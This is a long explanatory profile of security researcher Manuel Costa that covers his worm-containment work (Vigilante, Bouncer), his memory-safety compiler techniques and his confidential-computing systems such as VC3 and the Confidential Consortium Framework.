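# Manuel Costa: career and research in software security, confidential computing and AI agent security

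## Education, posts and the security ideas behind the work

Manuel Costa is a computer scientist at Microsoft in Cambridge, England, who works on computer security. Most of his papers concern software that someone is trying to subvert. In the 2000s the attackers were people who wrote internet worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer without human help. In the 2010s they were malicious administrators inside cloud companies, and since 2025 they have been people who hide instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. An AI agent is a language model in a loop that can call tools, such as sending email, to carry out a task. Costa wrote almost all of these papers with others, some of whom collaborated with him for a decade or more.

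The name is common, but the papers appear to be the work of one person. The best evidence is a Microsoft alias, manuelc. *Vigilante* (Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2008), a long journal article on stopping worms, gives manuelc@microsoft.com as the contact address. Microsoft Research's publication list under the same alias runs from August 1996 to February 2026 and includes the worm, cloud and AI agent papers. Such lists sometimes mix up namesakes, but the co-authors also point to one person. Miguel Castro, who wrote with Costa in Lisbon in 1996, is a co-author on most of Costa's papers from 2004 to 2010. A Microsoft patent, *Practical network node coordinate estimation* (Castro, Costa and colleagues), offers slight further support. It gives the full name as Manuel Silverio da Silva Costa, which would explain the "msc" in Costa's old Lisbon email address.

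### Lisbon, 1996

Costa's first two known papers list the address of IST - INESC in Lisbon. IST is the Instituto Superior Técnico, an engineering school, and INESC is a research institute closely tied to it. Both papers are about distributed shared memory, software that lets programs on several networked computers read and write data as though they shared one memory.

The first, *Efficient and Flexible Object Sharing* (Castro, Sequeira and colleagues, August 1996), presented DiSOM, a shared-memory system for networks of dissimilar machines. DiSOM kept the programmer's view of memory simple but gave fine control over communication, so people who knew their application well could make it faster. Costa was the third of four authors and Paulo Guedes the last.

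Costa was first author of the second paper, *Lightweight Logging for Lazy Release Consistent Distributed Shared Memory* (Costa, Guedes and colleagues, October 1996). The more machines share a long computation, the more likely it is that one will fail before the end, and Costa and his colleagues wanted a low-overhead way to recover. The obvious approach was to log the information needed to rebuild the failed machine's state, but the common belief was that this had to be slow.

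They got round this by noticing that TreadMarks, the existing system they built on, already kept most of the information they needed. TreadMarks sends information about changes between processes when they synchronise, for example when one takes over a lock from another, and each process keeps its record of changes for a while afterwards. The new algorithm therefore only had to record when each transfer happened, as a pair of timestamps in the memory of both sender and receiver. After a crash, the system restarts the failed process on another processor from its last saved checkpoint and gives it an equivalent sequence of updates. Every read then returns what it returned the first time, and the surviving processes never have to roll back.

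While nothing failed, the method sent no extra messages, added one integer to one existing type of message, and barely slowed the programs. On its own it could handle only one failure at a time, so the processes occasionally saved a joint checkpoint for the rarer case of several at once.

Nobody in this paper is malicious. Machines crash, but they don't lie.

It is unknown whether Costa was a student or a member of staff in Lisbon, or where Costa took a first degree. The next seven years are also unaccounted for, as Microsoft's publication list for Costa has nothing between October 1996 and January 2004.

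### The Cambridge PhD

According to the University of Cambridge's *List of PhD students by supervisor*, Costa's doctorate ran from 1 October 2003 to 17 April 2007 under Jon Crowcroft, a networking researcher in the Computer Laboratory who also co-authored the worm papers. Crowcroft's personal list of past students, *PhD Family Tree of Jon's*, has Costa at number 29 with the note "Vigilante, with Microsoft Research". The project was a joint one and Costa works at Microsoft Research, so the note could refer to either.

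Before Costa turned to worms, his topic was "Peer-to-peer network layer", according to the university's entry, and his first work from this period fits it. *PIC*, by Costa, Castro and colleagues, describes a way to estimate the delay between two computers on the internet without measuring every pair. The method gives each computer a position in an abstract space, which has eight dimensions in one version described in the patent. A new computer measures its delay to several computers that already have positions (at least one more than the number of dimensions), then searches for the coordinates that best fit those measurements. It can then estimate its delay to any other positioned computer by calculating the distance between their positions.

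Any computer with a position can serve as a reference, which avoids relying on a few central machines but means relying on strangers' computers. Costa's work addressed the risk of dishonest participants before it addressed worms. In a January 2004 seminar, also titled *PIC*, Costa pointed out that in some earlier schemes of this kind a single malicious peer could make the coordinates arbitrarily wrong, and the patent includes a secure version of the procedure.

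Costa changed topic within about a year. On 4 November, Costa (2004) gave a Cambridge seminar, *Can we contain Internet worms?*, presenting preliminary results for Vigilante, a system in which computers detect a worm and warn one another. Vigilante became the subject of Costa's thesis, *End-to-End Containment of Internet Worm Epidemics*.

Microsoft Research dates Costa's thesis to October 2006, while researchr, an online bibliography, dates it to 2007. Both are probably right, because Costa likely submitted the thesis in the autumn and the university's closing date of April 2007 likely marks its formal approval.

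It is unclear exactly when Costa joined Microsoft. The patent application dates from 2003, the year the PhD began, and Microsoft was its original owner. The PIC paper lists Costa's affiliation as Microsoft Research, Cambridge, and does not mention the university. Costa's connection with Microsoft therefore dates from 2003 at the latest, but it is not known whether Costa started as an employee, an intern or something else. The 2008 worm article lists both Microsoft and the university. Because the article appeared more than a year and a half after the PhD ended, the university affiliation probably reflects where Costa did the research, and there is no sign of a later university post.

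### Posts at Microsoft

Three of Costa's job titles are on record, but none has a start date. ExecutiveBiz called Costa a principal researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge in its article *Microsoft Unveils New Cloud Security Tool; Manuel Costa Comments*. The article covers an 18 May announcement about a cloud system called VC3. The year was very likely 2015, because Costa and colleagues presented the VC3 paper that May.

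A speaker biography from the events company Kisaco Research lists Costa as Partner Research Manager at the same laboratory, in charge of its research on confidential computing (keeping data protected while it is being processed). The biography is undated, but another speaker's entry on the same page mentions a job held until 2020, so Costa probably had this title into the early 2020s. The biography, which is promotional, also credits Costa with designs and code running on more than a billion computers, but it doesn't name the software. The most likely candidate is a protection for C and C++ programs that Costa, Donnelly and Black presented in */Guard* while all three were at Microsoft Research Cambridge.

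Costa's highest title is "VP, Distinguished Engineer". It appears in Microsoft Research's *Security at MSR* and on Microsoft Research's page for the Confidential Consortium Framework, an open-source project with Costa among its sponsors. It also appears on the page for *Confidential Computing* (2018), a conference session with Mark Russinovich and others, but the Kisaco biography points to a promotion after 2018, and Microsoft's website seems to fill in such titles from people's current profiles.

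Many sources call Costa a Microsoft Research scientist, which is accurate for most of Costa's career but not all of it. The Confidential Computing group at Microsoft Research's Cambridge laboratory is now Azure Research – Security and Privacy, according to *Azure Research* (2019), a Microsoft Research web page last modified in October 2025. The group is now in the office of the chief technology officer of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Russinovich, a frequent co-author of Costa's, holds that post. The group's page is still on the Microsoft Research website, so the move is easy to miss.

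No announcement gives a date for the move. A Microsoft advertisement for 2023 internships on the graduate jobs site Bright Network still used the group's old name and placed it in Microsoft Research Cambridge. Fournet (2024), *Confidential Computing*, a set of slides from April 2024 by a long-standing colleague of Costa's, lists the affiliation as "Azure Research" and links to the new group. Allowing for internship advertisements going out some months early, the change happened between late 2022 and April 2024.

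Costa was on the group's list of people in October 2025 and published a paper with several other members in February 2026. The list doesn't include job titles, so it is unclear whether Costa still leads the group. Costa's title is probably still "VP, Distinguished Engineer", but none of the pages that give it are dated precisely enough to confirm this.

### Five terms and one small program

In the 2008 article, Costa and colleagues use the example of a program that accepts messages from strangers on the internet. It checks the first byte of a message, copies the next two fields into memory, and then runs a command that records the visit in a log. The programmer forgot to check that the first of those fields fits into the eight bytes set aside for it. This is a memory error, a defect that lets code read or write memory outside the object it was meant to use.

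*Integrity* means that only those trusted to influence data or behaviour have done so. Suppose a program takes two fields from a stranger and runs a logging command. The stranger may legitimately influence some things, such as the contents of the fields, but only the programmer should decide what the command does. If the first field is too long, it spills into neighbouring memory, and a careful sender can use this to make the second field overwrite the command. The program then runs whatever the stranger wrote in place of the logging command, and nothing looks broken from outside.

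*Confidentiality* means that data reaches only those permitted to read it. Suppose the same program also holds a list of customers. A stranger who controls the command can probably send the list out, so a loss of integrity often leads to a loss of confidentiality. But either can be lost without the other. A vandal could wreck the log without learning any names, and a program that does exactly what its author wrote can still reveal a customer's details if the author carelessly put them in an error message.

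Whether the program is secure depends on what you assume the stranger can do. A *threat model* is a statement of what an attacker can do and which components are assumed trustworthy. A reasonable one here might be that the stranger has studied the program and can send it any bytes, any number of times, but has no other access to the computer or its operating system. Under that model, fixing the length check makes the program much more secure.

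If the program runs on a rented machine in a cloud company's data centre, the attacker could be one of the company's administrators. The length check is still correct and worth having, but it does nothing against someone who can read the machine's memory. Two security papers can therefore both be right and still seem to contradict each other, because they may be defending against different people. Costa's 1996 recovery algorithm would fail if a machine gave false information, but Costa and colleagues only set out to handle crashes.

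The *trusted computing base* is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. These parts are called "trusted" because the guarantee depends on them, not because they have been shown to be reliable. For the message program, the base includes the processor, the operating system and whatever code does the checking. The usual advice is to keep the base small so that there is less to get wrong and less to inspect, though even a small base can contain a serious bug.

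Costa and colleagues applied this advice in Vigilante. When one computer warns another about a worm, the second needs to check that the warning is genuine. Running the sender's detection software would mean trusting the code of every kind of detector in use, so Costa and colleagues gave all warnings a common format that one verification mechanism can check. The same concern is prominent in the cloud work. In *Toward Confidential Cloud Computing*, Russinovich, Costa and colleagues include a minimal trusted computing base among the things cloud customers expect for sensitive work, and want customers to be able to specify exactly what is in it.

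*Taint tracking* means marking data by its origin, copying the mark to anything derived from that data, and checking for the mark before a dangerous use. In the example, every byte of the stranger's message gets a mark on arrival. When the program copies the second field over the logging command, it copies the marks too. Just before the program runs the command, a check finds that part of it came from the network and stops the program.

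The check uses only where the bytes came from and what the program is about to do with them. It doesn't require any information about the missing length test, so it can catch an attack on a flaw that nobody has discovered yet. Costa and colleagues call their version dynamic data-flow analysis. Tracking data through the program as it runs slows the program down, and they warn that the slowdown might be too great for a busy database server.

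Someone also has to decide which uses of a stranger's bytes count as dangerous, because a program that couldn't use them at all would be safe but useless. Simple tracking follows copies of marked data better than it follows decisions based on that data. If the program uses a marked byte to choose between two commands that the programmer wrote in advance, the chosen command carries no mark, even though the stranger picked it. That is the right result for a menu, but not if one of the commands deletes the log.

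## Containing worms and memory errors

The Slammer worm of 2003 infected about 75,000 copies of Microsoft's SQL Server database. During the outbreak, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, too fast for anyone to read a warning and install a fix. Costa and colleagues published Vigilante, a way to contain such worms without waiting for a human, in October 2005, and described the full design and tests in a much longer article in 2008.

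Vigilante detects worms on the computers that run the vulnerable software, where it can observe an attack taking effect. Earlier automatic systems mostly looked for suspicious patterns in network traffic. The traffic doesn't reveal the program flaw that a worm exploits, so those systems could miss worms or block harmless messages.

### From alarm to filter

Vigilante starts by marking all data that arrives from the network and following it through the program, a technique called taint tracking. A detector is any computer that runs a specially monitored copy of a program. It raises an alarm if the processor is about to run marked bytes as code, if a marked value is about to determine which instruction runs next, or if the program passes marked bytes to a sensitive function, such as one that starts another program.

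The overwritten logging command described earlier is an attack on a sensitive function, but a worm could also take over the same small program through a return address. When a program calls a function, it stores this address, the place in the code to go back to afterwards, near the function's variables. In the logging program, it sits 12 bytes after the start of the eight-byte field. An overlong field overwrites it, so when the function finishes, the program would jump to a place the sender chose. The detector catches this just before the jump because the address now consists of marked bytes. None of the worm's code has run yet, so it can't check whether the machine is monitored and behave harmlessly if it is.

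This check misses some attacks. It can't detect a guessed password or a deliberate back door, and it doesn't track values that the program calculates from network data, only those it copies. It also raises occasional false alarms, for example when a program checks a number from the network and then legitimately uses it to choose where to jump.

After an alarm, the detector writes a self-certifying alert, which contains the information needed to repeat the attack. The alert identifies the program, includes the messages that triggered the alarm, and gives the position of the bytes that took control. The detector finds this position by numbering incoming bytes. If a message occupies bytes 100 to 127 and the overwritten return address begins with byte 113, the position is 13. The alert for Slammer was only 457 bytes, including 376 bytes for the worm's own message.

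A computer that receives the alert tests it on a copy of the program inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. The copy contains an extra function that only reports that it has run. The receiver puts the address of this function at position 13 in the message and sends the message to the copy. If the function runs, the program is vulnerable, because whoever writes the message can choose what the program does next.

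Because of this test, the computers don't have to trust one another. A false alert fails it, whether the sender was malicious or had a faulty detector. An attacker who joins the network can waste other people's time, but Costa and colleagues limit this by having computers forward only alerts they have verified, ignore repeats, and cap the number they will check from each neighbour. The computers must still trust a certification authority, which issues each computer's identity to stop one attacker posing as thousands of participants, and the virtual machine, which has to contain whatever runs inside it.

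Each vulnerable computer then makes its own filter, so it doesn't have to accept one from a stranger. It pauses the real program, replays the attack, and records every point where the program's path depended on the message. It also produces a looser version without the conditions that probably don't matter. For Slammer, the looser version checks only that the first byte is 4 and that no later byte is zero until the ones that overwrite the return address. It doesn't depend on the worm's code, so rewriting that code doesn't help the attacker. If a message matches only the looser version, the computer lets the slow detector decide, to avoid blocking innocent traffic.

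### Three real worms and a simulated internet

In tests by Costa and colleagues, Vigilante detected the Slammer, Blaster and CodeRed worms. It also detected all 18 attacks in a standard set of artificial attacks, while the best earlier tools had detected half of them.

| | Slammer | Blaster | CodeRed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program attacked | SQL Server | Windows RPC service | IIS web server |
| Computers infected in the real outbreak | about 75,000 | about 500,000 (estimate) | about 360,000 |
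| Time to produce an alert | 18 ms | 206 ms | 2,667 ms |
| Time to verify it | 10 ms | 18 ms | 75 ms |
| Time from attack on a detector to verification on a vulnerable computer, through three relays | 79 ms | 305 ms | 3,044 ms |
| Processor time used by interception and filters, under attack | 0.2% | 0.76% | 2.07% |

The filters add little overhead, but the detector increased response times by a factor of 38 for the RPC service, 50 for IIS and 51 for SQL Server, which is too slow for a busy server. Vigilante therefore needs to work with few detectors, preferably on decoy machines that no legitimate user contacts.

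To find out how few, Costa and colleagues simulated outbreaks among 500,000 computers, using a standard epidemic equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − p − I/S)

Here *I* is the number of infected computers, *S* is the number that run the vulnerable program, *p* is the share of those that are detectors, and β is the infection rate. The worm spreads almost exponentially at first, then slows down as it runs out of targets. In the simulation, the first detector it hits sends out an alert, which has to reach the other vulnerable computers before the worm does.

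Each of the three worms infected less than 5% of the vulnerable population when *p* was 0.001, or one detector for every thousand susceptible computers, even when infected machines bombarded their neighbours with fake alerts. A rough calculation makes this plausible. On average, a worm will probe about a thousand susceptible computers before it reaches a detector, which is a little over 1% of the total for Slammer, and the alert then takes about 2.5 seconds to reach nearly everyone. Containment became much less reliable when verification took a full second, when the worm spread eight times as fast as Slammer, or when 10,000 computers were infected at the start.

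The simulation favoured Vigilante by assuming that every computer belonged to the alert network and that the 1,000 relays passing on the alerts could not be infected. It therefore supports the claim that a few detectors are enough, but provides little evidence of what would happen if only a few organisations had installed Vigilante.

### Bouncer: filters that are harder to get around

A Vigilante filter blocks variants of an attack that follow the same path through the program. The looser filter for Slammer happens to cover every variant, but an attacker can evade the one for CodeRed by putting a plus or percent sign where the original worm had the letter X. The Blaster filter may miss an attack that places the dangerous text elsewhere in the message.

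In *Bouncer* (2007), Costa, Castro and colleagues tried to close these gaps. Their example is a program that checks whether the third byte of a message is 1 and, if so, copies the rest into a space that is too small. Any such message with at least 1,013 nonzero bytes after the third overflows that space. Suppose the captured attack began with three 1s, followed by 1,500 nonzero bytes and a zero. Replaying it produces a filter that blocks a message only if the first two bytes are positive and the run of nonzero bytes is exactly 1,500 long. An attacker could get past the filter by sending 1,400 nonzero bytes instead.

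Bouncer loosens the filter in three ways:

- For common library functions, such as the text-formatting function that overflows here, it uses a template that gives the exact condition for an overflow. This replaces "exactly 1,500" with "at least 1,013".
- It works backwards from the overflow and discards tests whose outcome made no difference, which removes the conditions on the first two bytes. Costa and colleagues call this precondition slicing.
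- It deletes or duplicates bytes in the captured attack, keeps the versions that still work, and builds a filter from each of them.

They tried it on flaws in four real programs. The finished filters for SQL Server and stunnel, an encryption tool, blocked every possible attack on the flaws, as far as a detailed manual analysis could establish. The filters for two small web servers, ghttpd and nullhttpd, still missed some attacks. An attacker could get past the ghttpd filter by adding spaces, which the server ignores, before the word "GET".

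Bouncer took 4.7 hours to finish the SQL Server filter and 16.2 hours for stunnel, and it hit the 24-hour limit on both web servers. That is too slow to stop a worm like Slammer, but a first filter is ready within tens of seconds and can be used while the search continues. Costa and colleagues also estimated that a company with 1,000 machines could finish either of the two completed filters in under a minute. Another limitation is that the prototype used information gathered while compiling the program from its source code, whereas Vigilante works on programs as shipped. The filters reduced the throughput of the two servers tested, SQL Server and nullhttpd, by less than 1%.

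Bouncer also helped keep programs running during attacks. If a program stops whenever it detects an attack, the attacker can't take it over but can keep forcing it to restart. SQL Server took about five seconds to restart, so 12 attacks a minute cut its throughput by more than 90%. With a Bouncer filter in front of it, the same attacks had a negligible effect.

### Checking writes

Each filter is built from an attack, so a real or decoy machine has to be attacked first. From 2006, Costa and several of the same colleagues also worked on compilers that build checks into a program before anyone attacks it.

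Castro, Costa and Tim Harris presented the earliest of these methods, data-flow integrity, in *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, published in November 2006. For each instruction that reads a value, the compiler lists the instructions that could properly have written it. While the program runs, a table records which instruction last wrote to each memory location. If an instruction reads a value written by one that isn't on its list, the program raises an error. Bouncer used this method to detect attacks.

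Costa and colleagues called its overhead low in the Bouncer paper, which is fair compared with a fiftyfold slowdown, but it still roughly doubled the running time of processor-heavy programs. *Preventing memory error exploits with WIT* (Akritidis, Cadar and colleagues, 2008) put the average overhead at 104% and offered write integrity testing, an alternative with much lower overhead. Periklis Akritidis, the first author, was a Cambridge student interning at Microsoft, and Costa was the fourth of five authors.

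Their example is a small web server that copies a visitor's command into a 1,024-byte space. The next object in memory holds the name of the directory containing the programs that visitors may run. If the command is too long, it overwrites the directory name, and the visitor can then run any program on the machine.

At compile time, write integrity testing works out which objects each write instruction may modify. It gives the instruction and its permitted objects the same number, called a colour. Here the command and the instruction that copies it get colour 3, and the directory name gets colour 4. The compiler inserts eight-byte guards with colour 0 between such objects. A table holds the colour of every eight bytes of memory, and before each risky write the program compares the instruction's colour with the destination's. The first 1,024 bytes of the command pass this check. The next byte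 would land on a guard, whose colour doesn't match the instruction's, so the program stops.

Write integrity testing also assigns colours to functions. Programs often store the address of a function and call it later, and an attacker who overwrites the address can redirect the call. Write integrity testing allows the call only if the function has the colour assigned to the calling instruction.

The method slowed 18 benchmark programs by 7% on average and 25% at worst, and increased memory use by about 13%. It reduced a web server's throughput by at most 4.8%. It stopped every attack that Akritidis and colleagues tried, including the one the Slammer worm used.

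The method's overhead is low largely because it doesn't check reads. An attacker may be able to make the program read past the end of an object and send back the data there, so the method protects integrity much better than confidentiality. Akritidis and colleagues tried checking reads as well, but this could more than triple the overhead, and they decided it wasn't worth it for most programs. The method also misses overflows inside a single object, because the whole object has one colour, and it may miss a write to the wrong object if the compiler couldn't distinguish the two objects and gave them the same colour. How often that happens depends on the program. In the compression program bzip2, 88% of write instructions could reach at most one object even in the worst case, but the separation was much poorer in programs that create many objects as they run. The guards still catch overflows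 that write sequentially past the end of an object, which are the most common kind.

### Baggy bounds checking

Bounds checking covers both reads and writes. When a program calculates a new address from a pointer (a stored memory address), it checks that the result is still within the same object. The slow part is looking up where the object begins and ends. In *Baggy Bounds Checking*, Akritidis, Costa and colleagues (2009) made the lookup faster by using slightly imprecise limits for where objects end.

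The allocator, the code that hands out memory, rounds a 50-byte object up to 64 bytes, the next power of two. It places the object at an address that is a multiple of 64, such as 4,160. The program then only needs to store the exponent *e*, which fits in a single byte. Here *e* is 6, because 2⁶ = 64. The bounds table has one entry for every 16 bytes of memory, so this object has four entries, all containing 6.

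Now suppose the program has a pointer *p* to address 4,180, which is 20 bytes into the object. It looks up *e* and can recover everything else:

size = 2ᵉ = 64

base = *p* with its lowest *e* bits set to zero = 4,160

If the program adds 60 to the pointer, the new address *p′* is 4,240, which is beyond the last permitted address of 4,223. In practice the program doesn't even calculate the limits. Two addresses lie in the same block exactly when they differ only in their lowest *e* bits, so one test is enough:

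(*p* XOR *p′*) >> *e* = 0

XOR picks out the bits in which the two addresses differ, and the shift throws away the lowest six. Here the answer is 3, so the check fails and the program reports an error. (C programs often move a pointer just outside an object and back again. If it strays by no more than eight bytes, the program marks the pointer and stops only if something tries to use it.)

Adding 40 instead gives 4,220, which passes even though it is 60 bytes into a 50-byte object. This is still a bug, but the 14 spare bytes belong to no other object, and the allocator clears them in advance so that a stray read won't return old data. Akritidis and colleagues found a harmless overflow into the padding in one of their benchmarks.

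The average slowdown was zero on one set of benchmarks, because the new allocator saved as much time as the checks added. It was 60% on a more demanding set, where memory use also rose by 15%. That is much slower than write integrity testing, but the average slowdown was 900% when Akritidis and colleagues swapped in the search tree that earlier bounds checkers had used. The Apache web server lost 8% of its throughput.

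Baggy bounds checking stopped 17 of the 18 artificial attacks. In the other, an array overflows onto a pointer inside the same structure, so the write stays within the block. Write integrity testing doesn't detect that overflow either, but it stops the attack one step later, when the program uses the corrupted pointer to overwrite a return address. Baggy bounds checking also gives no real protection to memory allocated by libraries that the compiler hasn't processed. Because it checks only bounds, it doesn't detect when a program uses an object after freeing it.

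### What reached products

Microsoft Research says that Costa's team contributed directly to Control Flow Guard, and that this feature protects most of Microsoft's systems and applications. Just before a program calls a function through a stored address, Control Flow Guard checks that a function may legitimately begin there. This is close to the function check in write integrity testing with a single colour for all functions. Control Flow Guard has no equivalent of the write checks, so it wouldn't stop the attack on the web server's directory name, which never redirects a call. Akritidis and colleagues credit the general idea behind Control Flow Guard to earlier researchers, including Martín Abadi and others in 2005.

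Microsoft Research credits the whole team and doesn't say what Costa did. The best evidence that he contributed personally is the */Guard* presentation by Costa, Donnelly and Black, which shares its name with the compiler option that turns on Control Flow Guard. Costa very probably worked on the feature, but it is unknown how the three divided the work or who else at Microsoft built the finished version.

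The same team also says it pioneered memory tagging, linking to the write integrity testing paper, and malware containment, linking to Vigilante. It says several hardware and software products across the industry have adopted these techniques, but it doesn't name any. The memory tagging claim is reasonable, though others deserve some of the credit. In hardware memory tagging, each pointer carries a small tag that must match the tag of the memory it points to, whereas write integrity testing gives colours to instructions. Akritidis and colleagues themselves described concurrent work by Clause and others that coloured pointers and checked reads as well as writes, which is closer to what the hardware does.

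## Protecting data from the cloud operator

The defences against worms and memory errors all rely on an operating system that the attacker does not control. In the papers that Costa and colleagues published from 2014, the attacker may be an administrator at a cloud company, or someone who has broken into the operating system or the hypervisor, the software that divides one machine among several customers.

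Encryption already protected data on disks and networks, but an ordinary processor has to work on unencrypted data. A *trusted execution environment* is an isolated area whose code and data the processor hardware protects from the rest of the machine and from its operator. Most of this work builds on Intel's SGX design, in which the area is called an enclave. The processor blocks any attempt to read or write a running enclave from outside, and it encrypts the enclave's data before it leaves the chip for main memory.

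The operator still loads the code, so it could load different code. *Remote attestation* lets a remote user check what was loaded. As the enclave starts, the processor computes a digest, a short fingerprint of everything in the enclave, and signs it with its own key. The user verifies the signature and sends the keys that decrypt the data only if the digest matches that of the correct code. If the operating system has tampered with the code, the digests won't match.

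### VC3

*VC3*, by Felix Schuster, Costa and colleagues, applied this to large data-processing jobs in May 2015. A first version had appeared as a technical report in February 2014. The Register (2015) described Schuster, the first author, as the leader of the research, so VC3 is not mainly Costa's system, although Costa commented on it for the press.

VC3 runs MapReduce jobs, which split a large computation among many machines. To count the votes in an election, for example, "mappers" go through batches of ballots and output a candidate's name for each vote, and "reducers" add up the votes for each name. Hadoop, a widely used program, distributes the work and restarts tasks that fail.

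The user writes the map and reduce functions in C++ and encrypts them. The functions, the ballots, the intermediate votes and the totals are unencrypted only inside the processor chip. Public code in each enclave handles keys and messages, and exchanges encrypted data with Hadoop through two functions, one for reading and one for writing. Hadoop, the operating system and the hypervisor therefore stay outside the trusted computing base. The public code has about 5,500 lines, nearly half of them standard cryptography. Haven, a system from the same period, put a version of Windows 8 inside the enclave to run existing programs, which made its trusted software several orders of magnitude larger.

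Before a job starts, each enclave sends the user its own key and two signed statements. The SGX processor signs the first, which covers the digest. The cloud provider's signing enclave signs the second, which confirms that the machine is in the provider's data centre. Without the second statement, an attacker could buy an SGX processor, extract its secret key, and impersonate a machine in the cloud.

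Encryption alone wouldn't stop the operator from dropping a batch of ballots or counting one twice. VC3 catches this with a set of cross-checks:

- Every input batch has a unique identifier. A mapper won't process the same batch twice, and reports which batches it processed.
- Each mapper numbers the messages it sends to each reducer and finishes with a total. A reducer that receives too few messages, or duplicates, stops without issuing its final report.
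- Each reducer reports which mappers it heard from.
- A verifier, which can run on the user's own computer, checks that every reducer reported, that they all heard from the same complete set of mappers, and that the mappers covered every batch exactly once.

The third check is needed because reducers don't know in advance how many mappers there will be. If the operator hid one mapper's entire output from a reducer, the reducer wouldn't notice, but its list would be missing that mapper. The operator can still refuse to run the job. Schuster and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a job that passes verification has a correct and complete result.

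Network traffic still leaks some information. All votes for one candidate have to reach the same reducer, so someone watching the network could count the messages and learn how the vote split, though not which candidate won. Jobs with many different keys leak much less this way.

### What the protection costs, and its debt to earlier work

An enclave keeps outsiders away from its memory, but the code inside can read and write the whole memory of the process around it. A stray write could put secrets where the operator can see them, and a stray read could bring in data that the operator planted. Schuster and colleagues therefore offered two optional levels of checking, which their compiler adds to the user's code. They measured the average slowdown for seven applications:

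| Protection | Whole job on Hadoop | Map stage alone |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption and verification | negligible | 4.3% |
| The same, plus checks on writes | 4.5% | 15.3% |
| The same, plus checks on writes and reads | 8% | 24.5% |

The first column looks better partly because Hadoop spends a lot of time starting tasks and waiting for disks and the network. Applications that mostly calculated barely slowed down even in the second column, but one that mostly moved data was 23% slower with basic protection and 63% slower with all the checks.

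The figures are best read as careful estimates, because none of this ran on real SGX hardware. Schuster and colleagues wrote an emulator that added a delay whenever the program entered or left an enclave. They couldn't simulate the processor's encryption of memory, but argued from the amount of memory traffic that it would add little overhead.

The write checks are clearly based on write integrity testing. They use the same kind of memory table, gaps between objects and limits on function calls, but VC3's version is simpler. The table stores one bit for every eight bytes, recording whether they are writable, instead of a colour. This makes the table an eighth of the size and spares the compiler elaborate analysis, but the checks miss a stray write that jumps over a gap and lands in another writable object. Schuster and colleagues say only that their rules "share some properties" with the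 earlier method, which seems fair, since the checks that keep reads and writes inside the enclave are new.

### The Confidential Consortium Framework

VC3 runs a job that ends, for one user, whereas the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) is for services that run for years on behalf of several organisations that don't fully trust one another. *CCF* (Russinovich, Ashton and colleagues, 2019) first presented the framework as a way to build private blockchains for a known group of members. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) later described it as a general framework for shared applications.

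One of their examples is a group of banks that runs a common system for accounts and transfers. Several machines, called nodes, each run the banking code in an enclave. One node, the primary, carries out each transfer, adds it to a ledger and copies the ledger to the others. If the primary fails, the others elect a new one. The service keeps running as long as a majority of nodes still works, so five nodes can tolerate two crashes.

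The operator controls the disks that store the ledger, so CCF encrypts private entries and computes a hash of each transaction. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single top hash depends on the whole ledger. The primary regularly signs this top hash. A transaction counts as committed only when a signature follows it and a majority of nodes hold both. A customer can ask for a receipt for a transaction, which consists of the signature and the few hashes needed to connect that transaction to the top hash. Four hashes are enough in a ledger of ten entries. An auditor can check the receipt offline without seeing any other transaction.

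Signatures don't prevent a malicious host from restoring an old but genuine copy of the ledger. To guard against this, CCF doesn't let a crashed node resume from its disk. The node must join again as a new node, with up-to-date records from the others. If most nodes fail at once, the members can rebuild the service from a single copy of the ledger, but the latest transactions may be lost. The rebuilt service has a new cryptographic identity, so users can tell that it was rebuilt.

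The organisations in the consortium control the service by voting, under rules they write into a program called the constitution. By default, a proposal to change the banking code, add a member or admit a node needs votes from more than half the members, and the ledger publicly records every signed vote. A consortium can choose other rules, such as a veto for its main members. Members also hold shares of the key needed for recovery, and any *k* of them can reconstruct it. If *k* is too high, a few lost keys make recovery impossible, and if it is too low, a small group with a copy of the ledger could presumably decrypt everyone's data.

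Howard and colleagues measured CCF on real SGX processors in Azure, using five nodes and a simple application that stores and retrieves 20-character messages:

| Requests per second | With SGX | Without SGX |
|---|---|---|
| Writes, C++ application | 64,800 | 118,000 |
| Reads, C++ application | 881,000 | 1,240,000 |
| Writes, JavaScript application | 15,700 | 33,700 |
| Reads, JavaScript application | 90,700 | 219,000 |

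SGX reduced the C++ version's write throughput by 45% and its read throughput by 29%. These reductions are far larger than the VC3 estimates, but overhead is much harder to keep low in a service that handles thousands of tiny requests than in a long calculation. With SGX, the C++ version still handled 64,800 writes a second, which is plenty for most consortia.

Microsoft Research lists Costa as one of the project's three "sponsors", with Mark Russinovich and Matt Kerner, an Azure general manager. The project page doesn't define the term, but all three hold senior posts and appear separately from the current team, so a sponsor is probably someone who gave the project senior backing, such as staff or money. The listing doesn't show that Costa led the design or ran the engineering. He is an author of both the 2019 report and the 2023 paper, but both author lists are alphabetical after the first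 name, so his place in them doesn't indicate his role.

Two Azure services, Azure Confidential Ledger and Azure Managed CCF, are built on CCF. Microsoft introduced the latter as a preview. Howard and colleagues reported that both services relied on CCF in production.

### Confidential containers

VC3 and CCF require programmers to write code specifically for an enclave. Many companies would rather move an existing program to the cloud unchanged. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and a confidential container runs that package inside a trusted execution environment. Microsoft Research lists two papers on the subject, from March 2023 and October 2024, with Matthew Johnson as first author and Costa as last. It also says the team contributed directly to the product Confidential Containers on Azure Container Instances.

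Howard and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote the container papers, acknowledge that this approach is easy to adopt but has a large trusted computing base, because everything in the package has to work correctly. It also gives less help to programs that must store data reliably, a task CCF was designed for.

Large packages also make attestation harder to use. A digest proves which code is running, but a customer has to know which digest to expect, and cloud services change constantly. As Fournet pointed out in 2024, most customers can't review and rebuild every update, and most providers can't wait for them to do so. The group proposed a public log, built on CCF, in which providers must register each new version before customers' software will accept it. The log leaves a permanent record that auditors can inspect and makes it hard to give one customer a special version in secret, but it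 can't prevent a provider from releasing bad code.

### Attacks on the hardware

The main objection to trusted execution environments is that the hardware leaks secrets. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets without breaking the encryption or the programs inside, often through side-channel attacks, which infer them from effects such as timing.

The processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data, is a common target of side-channel attacks. Different programs share the cache, so an attacker can fill part of it with data, wait, and then time a second read of the same data. A slow read means the victim has used that part of the cache in the meantime. If the victim looks up a table entry that depends on a secret key, the attacker learns something about the key. VC3's threat model explicitly excluded side channels.

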